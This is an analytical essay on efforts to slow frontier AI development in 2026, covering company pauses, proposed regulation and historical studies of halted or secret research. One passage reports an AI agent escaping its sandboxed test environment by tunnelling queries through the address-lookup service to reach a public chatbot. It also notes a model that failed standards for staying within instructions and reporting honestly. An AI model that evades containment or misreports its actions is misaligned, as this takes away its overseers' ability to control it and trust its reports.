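- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

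Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that companies would have no authority to ask for one in Europe, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem because they weren't selling products.

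Rivals agreed quickly. Within about a day, Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Altman also accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks but thought that keeping people confident in American companies justified them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

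They had agreed to much less than a slowdown. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but nobody had set one. Six days before Altman's message, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the company added that it didn't necessarily want rapid self-improvement, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was hoping for a slowdown. Altman also took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

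### OpenAI stops after accidents

OpenAI had already stopped training its most advanced models once when Altman endorsed Amodei's call in September, and it soon did so again. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had halted training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and moved resources to safety. On 20 September another agent escaped its test environment, which was supposed to have no internet access. During a search task, it used the service that translates web addresses into numbers to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training again and also stopped running its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

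OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at reasoning but fell short of the company's standards for staying within its instructions and telling users honestly what it had done. Customers lost less than one might expect. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that was almost as good at programming and using a computer, according to 梁's *你放假，AI在进化* (2026).

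| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Training its most advanced models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training and running its most advanced models | 11 days | An agent's escape from a test |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned date | The model missed safety thresholds |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, without an incident |

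*Pauses and delays at two frontier companies in 2026.*

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop training for a few weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that companies will slow down out of caution, because each pause began after something had gone wrong. Similarly, even an airline in fierce competition will ground its planes after a crash.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary first steps towards the laws Amodei wants. Anthropic meant to use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment,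 meaning how reliably it does what people intend. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects. The company would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

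Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent that day, though one day's price proves little.

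The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic has recently been moving. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine its data and interview its staff. The estimate is of how fast the models were improving at well-specified tasks, and METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

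If Anthropic had stopped improving its models altogether for six weeks and worked at the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still have made as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace, or 77 per cent more than the year before. The actual pause was only partial, since researchers could go on improving existing models and preparing the next one.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false claim. Outsiders can't settle this without the original schedule. The evaluators now inside the company might be able to, which is a good reason to have them.

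Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wondered whether anyone would follow. OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal instead of a delay. Its leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had already lost time, though not by choice. Its two training pauses total 25 days, more than half of Anthropic's six-week minimum.

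### How much a delay slows things down

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put Anthropic's measures into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

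The 14-day wait had a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This makes sense if new models do much of the work of building their successors, because the wait then holds up each generation before it can speed up the next, while a single delay happens only once.

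Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In Lifland's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These numbers are medians of very wide ranges and depend on guesses about how much AI will accelerate research. The model's ranking of the measures seems more reliable than its estimates of the delays. That ranking suggests that OpenAI's 11-day pause in September may have slowed its research more than a longer delay in pretraining would have, since OpenAI stopped running its best models as well as training them.

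### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits will be enormous, and he believes people can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. He wants another year or two to study current models before models reach critical levels of capability, because he thinks researchers can learn far more about alignment from them than from those of 2023.

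Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which makes what he is asking for hard to get. If the United States slowed down alone and used up its whole lead, it would gain at most the lower end of what he wants. To gain more, it would have to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too. Amodei hopes for some of both, through export controls on advanced chips and talks on safety.

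The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be far too short. According to Lifland, making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing and trying to slow China down.

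That plan uses up some of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, and a lead of six to 12 months doesn't leave long for negotiation. But it includes a fallback if negotiation fails, which many proposals for a pause lack. Whether it is better than Amodei's plan depends mostly on how long alignment will take. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Nobody has much evidence for the AI Futures Project's estimate of many years either. But underestimating the difficulty of alignment would be the worse mistake, because a slowdown that is too short may end in a disaster that nobody can reverse, while a pause that is too long would postpone cures and prosperity.

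The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would let the government block training or release when a model's safeguards lag behind its abilities. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too poor to avoid bitter disputes over whether safeguards are good enough. His group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could presumably measure without judging how dangerous a model is.

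OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. The measure is objective and takes little compute, but companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it into words the same way. Later training can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company might stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

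### Whether companies should set the pace

Some critics don't want companies to make these decisions at all. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's worries are genuine but thinks they come second to his business. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it didn't postpone going public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mainly criticizes the plan to put evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expects badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they check, and well-paid ones to depend on those companies' money.

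METR's November report is some evidence against him. METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But METR could only report that Anthropic was speeding up and had no power to slow it down. Anthropic had also invited METR in, and presumably could have chosen not to.

Amodei concedes part of Karpf's argument in his second essay. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, along with risk assessments and independent tests, and he would let states pass stricter rules. OpenAI's proposal is still closer to what Karpf fears. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

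In a blunter statement published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement, and its staff also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

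The accusation of hypocrisy is partly fair. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the speed as well as the care, and that a company in second place could still set a good example. Amodei agrees that it could, though he thinks it would have less influence. His concession weakens the case for staying ahead. The six-week delay will show how much of its lead Anthropic is prepared to risk.

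### Whether slowing down helps China

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI development in September. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and was going to keep it that way (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). People who hold this view think the danger from AI is smaller than the danger of letting a rival state have the best AI.

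Amodei also fears China, so he and Trump disagree mainly about how to use a lead over it. If the lead is large, the United States can use some of it on safety. By Amodei's estimate, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if China kept moving at full speed. The loss may be smaller, because some of China's progress depends on American work and would slow if that work slowed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind since American companies made it harder to train new models on the output of American models.

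The argument is stronger against a long pause by one country. After a year without American progress, a Chinese company might well be ahead, and it could be less careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival that fears losing cuts corners on safety. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's plan centres on negotiation. Joliot objected to Szilard's pact in 1939 for a similar reason.

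There has been a little progress towards an agreement. Trump refused to slow AI development, but in the same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, and the two countries are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither government has promised to slow down. But accidents made OpenAI stop, and a hotline would let each side learn about the other's accidents.

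### Staff who leave

Employees can act without waiting for governments or chief executives. On 8 October Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to employees. He asked people who are still building the systems they worry about to exercise restraint as individuals, much as Joseph Redmon had when he gave up computer vision.

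Whether leaving helps depends on the job. A hard-to-replace engineer who makes training faster slows the company down by resigning. If someone who tests finished models for dangerous behaviour resigns, the company may move just as fast and notice fewer dangers. Bengio's advice suits the engineer better, but the tester is probably more likely to take it.

One commenter on the LessWrong post about the delay argues the opposing view with invented odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and only a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. The same reasoning would lead a careful employee to keep working. But it assumes that her company is the careful one, and staff at several rival companies presumably believe that about their own.

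Leaving a company puts pressure on it only while it needs people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If candidates like these refused to work for any frontier company, the companies would all have to compete for a smaller pool of talent, but they may not need that talent for much longer. OpenAI said in September that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers, so its staff may have more power to slow it down by leaving now than they will in a year or two.

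## What has been measured about stopped and secret research

Whether Anthropic's six-week delay or an engineer's resignation slows AI down depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Economists have the same problem when they study any policy, and they usually handle it by comparing the people the policy affected with a similar group it didn't. Several have done this for research that someone stopped, hid or left behind. None of their studies is about AI, but they give a rough idea of how much work is lost and how soon other people make up for it.

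### Why case histories mislead

Failures of restraint usually leave evidence. Clearview has customers, and the ferret experiments were published. But if an engineer thinks of a dangerous device and drops the idea, there may be no record. Suppose people could have built 100 dangerous technologies but chose not to build 60 of them. If historians know about all 40 that were built but only six of the other 60, restraint will seem to have worked in six of 46 cases, or 13 per cent, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

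Other gaps in the record make restraint look more successful than it was. The geneticists' moratorium seemed universal partly because outsiders couldn't see into Soviet weapons laboratories. Someone who looks for examples of restraint also tends to find successes. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so a count of famous cases can't give a success rate.

Even a well-documented case can't show what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently. Historians have the German graphite measurements and the army's reports, but still disagree about whether publishing the American figure would have mattered.

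A comparison group gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without a rule. Suppose papers in one field fall from 100 a year to 80 after a new rule, while papers in a similar field without the rule rise from 100 to 120. The rule seems to have prevented 40 papers a year, not just the 20 by which output fell. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the two fields would have followed the same trend without the rule.

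### Limits on stem-cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans thought was wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. Most of the existing lines were contaminated by the mouse cells used to grow them, so they had little value for treating patients. States, companies and donors could still fund work on new lines.

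*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it. The study compared citations by American and foreign authors in both fields, up to 2007.

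American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by the final year it was too small to detect. It began in 2001, before the August announcement could have affected many published papers. Uncertainty about what the new president would do had probably already discouraged scientists.

The recovery came mainly from people with other sources of money. Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost caught up after 2003, while those elsewhere never quite did. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the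 recovery began.

Foreign laboratories also published more. Authors in Israel wrote 43 of the citing papers up to 2001 and 348 from 2002 on, an eightfold increase, while the American total rose less than fourfold, from 442 to 1,604. But Furman and colleagues measured the gap between the United States and other countries, which could have widened because American work slowed or because foreign work sped up. We therefore can't tell from their main result how much of the missing American work foreigners did instead.

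When the baseline is instead research on adult and animal stem cells, the Americans fell clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues trust that comparison less, because laboratories that gave up on embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal cells, so the policy probably affected that research too.

This case supports the replacement argument fairly well, since others did take over the work. But it took them about three years, and many of them were American scientists who had found a new funder. The policy removed funding but left the scientists in place. A similar limit would affect frontier AI much less, because private investors already pay for it. It might still affect university researchers, who would have to find a donor or a company to work with.

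### Patents under wartime secrecy

The stem-cell policy let scientists publish any research they could pay for. During the Second World War, by contrast, the US Patent Office let inventors keep working but forbade some of them to tell anyone about their inventions. It ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who broke an order could lose the patent and spend up to two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

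The US patent secrecy program of World War II had picked out the more important inventions, so secret patents eventually attracted more citations than ordinary ones, and a direct comparison would suggest that secrecy helped. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the date when the secrecy orders ended. Secrecy delayed applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, and those from 1945 hardly at all. Gross compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

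Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than secret patents from 1940. The difference appears in patents filed three or four years after the original, then fades. Some follow-up inventions seem never to have been made, but the ideas weren't permanently forgotten. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

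He also checked whether the inventions stayed secret by tracing how often 1,143 new technical terms from wartime patent titles appeared in other patents and in books. Terms from secret patents began to appear more often than the others only in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. Products were held back too. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appear in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

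Having a large share of their patent applications sealed made firms, especially small ones and those without a government contract, less likely to patent in the same fields for at least 15 years after the war. Patent records don't show whether these firms stopped inventing in those fields or kept inventing without applying for patents.

Gross's evidence is moderately encouraging for anyone considering a publication hold. Thousands of people kept quiet, and outsiders were slower to build on their work. But published text can't show what a rival had worked out in private, and Gross left out the atomic bomb patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. AI companies would also find it harder to keep a secret, because staff often move between them and they can't threaten engineers with prison, as the patent secrecy orders did. Selling a model also shows rivals what is possible, which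 a sealed patent application did not.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Hiding results slows rivals only if they need those results. The First World War provides a test, because it split the scientific world in two. Journals from the other side arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only their own side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies.

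Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent, relative to work from the scientists' own countries. The scientists probably hadn't seen the new papers, rather than ignoring them out of spite, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before.

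The study then compares scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the other side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who could rely on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The isolated scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

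War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result didn't change when chemists, who were the most likely to be working on weapons, were left out. It also didn't change when the analysis allowed for changes that affected a whole field on one side of the war.

The replacement argument assumes that rivals would keep up their pace after the leader withdrew, but the biochemists did not. The simple delay arithmetic leaves out copying, among other things. The work of Iaria and colleagues suggests that copying matters a lot, especially when the researchers who stop sharing their work are the best in their field.

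This effect would probably be smaller in AI. The biochemists lost access for years to nearly all of their German colleagues' recent work, while a company that withholds one training method takes away very little. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so part of the loss has happened, and their competitors have kept up anyway. If American and Chinese researchers stopped reading each other's papers, they would also miss the ones about safety.

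### When a leading scientist dies

Developers continued YOLO without Joseph Redmon, but one object detector is weak evidence of how replaceable leading researchers usually are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published. For comparison, they found 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

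After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The co-authors had produced only about 11 per cent of the papers, so their decline reduced the subfield's output by roughly 2 per cent, while the others' increase added nearly 8 per cent. Overall, output rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

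The extra papers came mostly from people new to the subfield, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist while she was alive.

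Of these studies, this one gives the replacement argument the most support. If a subfield doesn't shrink when its star scientist dies, it is unlikely to shrink when an ordinary researcher walks away. But the argument is that someone else will build the same thing, and the newcomers did something different. The subfield produced as many papers as before, but not necessarily the ones the dead scientist would have written. That difference could be what matters to a researcher deciding about one particular dangerous project.

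Someone who leaves a field over its dangers, unlike someone who dies, can also say why they left and influence who comes next. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few enormous teams do all the research. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect. One person leaving a team of hundreds may matter even less than a star biologist's death, but if a whole company left, few others could afford to replace it.

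### How often rivals reach the same result

Scientists who wonder whether declining to do research would achieve anything need to know how close the nearest rival is, as do those who worry about being beaten to a discovery. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, answered this question for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a public database, which keeps it hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads the same protein during that wait, both teams must have finished without seeing the other's result.

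Between 1999 and 2017 this happened to 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. Some teams finished very close together. In one case, a Californian team uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex a week before a Dutch team did, and its version became public two months before the Dutch one.

Hill and Stein estimated that the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it is about 3 per cent. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed guessed 27 per cent on average. Joliot's group also overestimated the competition in 1939, when it believed that physicists everywhere were counting neutrons.

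People who say a rival is about to build the same thing may therefore be overestimating their competition. In about 95 per cent of these projects, no rival had a finished structure when the first came out, so a team that withheld its result would usually have delayed it by more than a few months. It is unclear how much more. The count leaves out teams still at work, even those only a few weeks from finishing.

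Results for the average protein are also a poor guide to the most sought-after ones. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion study by Hill and Stein (2025), found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams completed them faster but with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These findings are some evidence from real laboratories of the corner-cutting that the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts, though a poor protein structure is much less dangerous than an unsafe AI system.

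The most valuable AI capabilities resemble the coveted proteins. OpenAI needed only about three weeks to match Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. A specialised capability with few buyers might be more like the average protein, so declining to build one could cause a much longer delay than a researcher's colleagues would expect.

### Collections of technologies nobody built

These studies measure what happens after a particular interruption, so they can't show how often people give up a tempting technology altogether. Some researchers have started collecting examples to fill that gap. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, describes dozens in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust",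 a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The project has investigated three cases and estimated how much they gave up in each.

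| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
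| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for covid alone | Ethics boards weigh the harm they allow more heavily than the harm of delay |

*The three cases investigated in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, with its estimates.*

The estimates are very rough, and some cases are more convincing than others. Nuclear power is the most convincing in one respect, because other countries ran reactors for decades, which shows that the technology worked. But many voters who opposed a plant feared for their own families, which isn't quite the concern for others that AI Impacts has in mind. Most of geoengineering's value lies in the future, and without the experiments it is hard to know whether the technology would deliver it.

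The vaccine trials are a reminder that restraint can be a mistake. If the estimate is even roughly right, at least 100,000 people died because of caution about infecting some willing volunteers. The people who decided also had little to gain from approving the trials, because an ethics board doesn't share in a trial's profits but gets the blame if a volunteer dies.

### What should count as restraint

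One objection to these collections is that people dropped many of the technologies because they were expensive or didn't work well, so no norm was needed to stop them. Maas's list is open to this objection because it covers every sort of delay, including those where nobody was trying to prevent harm. English investors long ignored mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and weavers went without the flying shuttle for 5,000 years because nobody thought of it.

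Maas accepts that cost, poor prospects or bureaucratic infighting explains many of the cases, and finds sincere concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few. But he also thinks hindsight misleads people into assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. The motives can also be hard to separate. Risk and cost both helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and much of the cost of such aircraft comes from shielding the crew from radiation.

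The two collections sometimes classify the same project differently. Excalibur was an American plan for a missile defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas lists it among weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts hasn't investigated it, but provisionally classifies it as a failure to pursue self-interest rather than a temptation that people resisted for the sake of others.

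A case should count as restraint only if there is evidence that the people involved could have built the technology, that building it would have been worthwhile for them, and that they declined mainly out of concern for harm to others. A working version is the best proof that they could have built it. Google's face recognition tool easily meets this condition, but mirror bacteria do not yet. Evidence that building it was worthwhile might be a customer, a budget, or a competitor who made money from the same thing. Motives are the hardest to establish. Records from the time are more reliable than later speeches, because a company that dropped a product for fear of lawsuits has reason to say later that it acted on ethical grounds.

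Google's decision was a real case of restraint, but Clearview went ahead anyway. A collection of cases that counts such decisions as successes will make restraint look more effective than it is.

Even a carefully checked collection of cases can't show how often restraint happens, because the collectors searched for restraint. Measuring its frequency would require a list of tempting technologies made without regard to how they turned out, such as all the weapons a defence ministry considered in a given decade. The count of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest, because it includes the countries that went on to build a bomb. It suggests that giving up is common even when the potential gain is large. But countries had many reasons to give up besides the harm a bomb might do to others, including the expense and pressure from allies.

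Maas doesn't think this history justifies much optimism about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long and uncertain programme with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. In August 2022, he judged that these conditions were weak or missing in AI. ChatGPT was released three months later, and AI companies have since had many products to sell while they develop the technology further.
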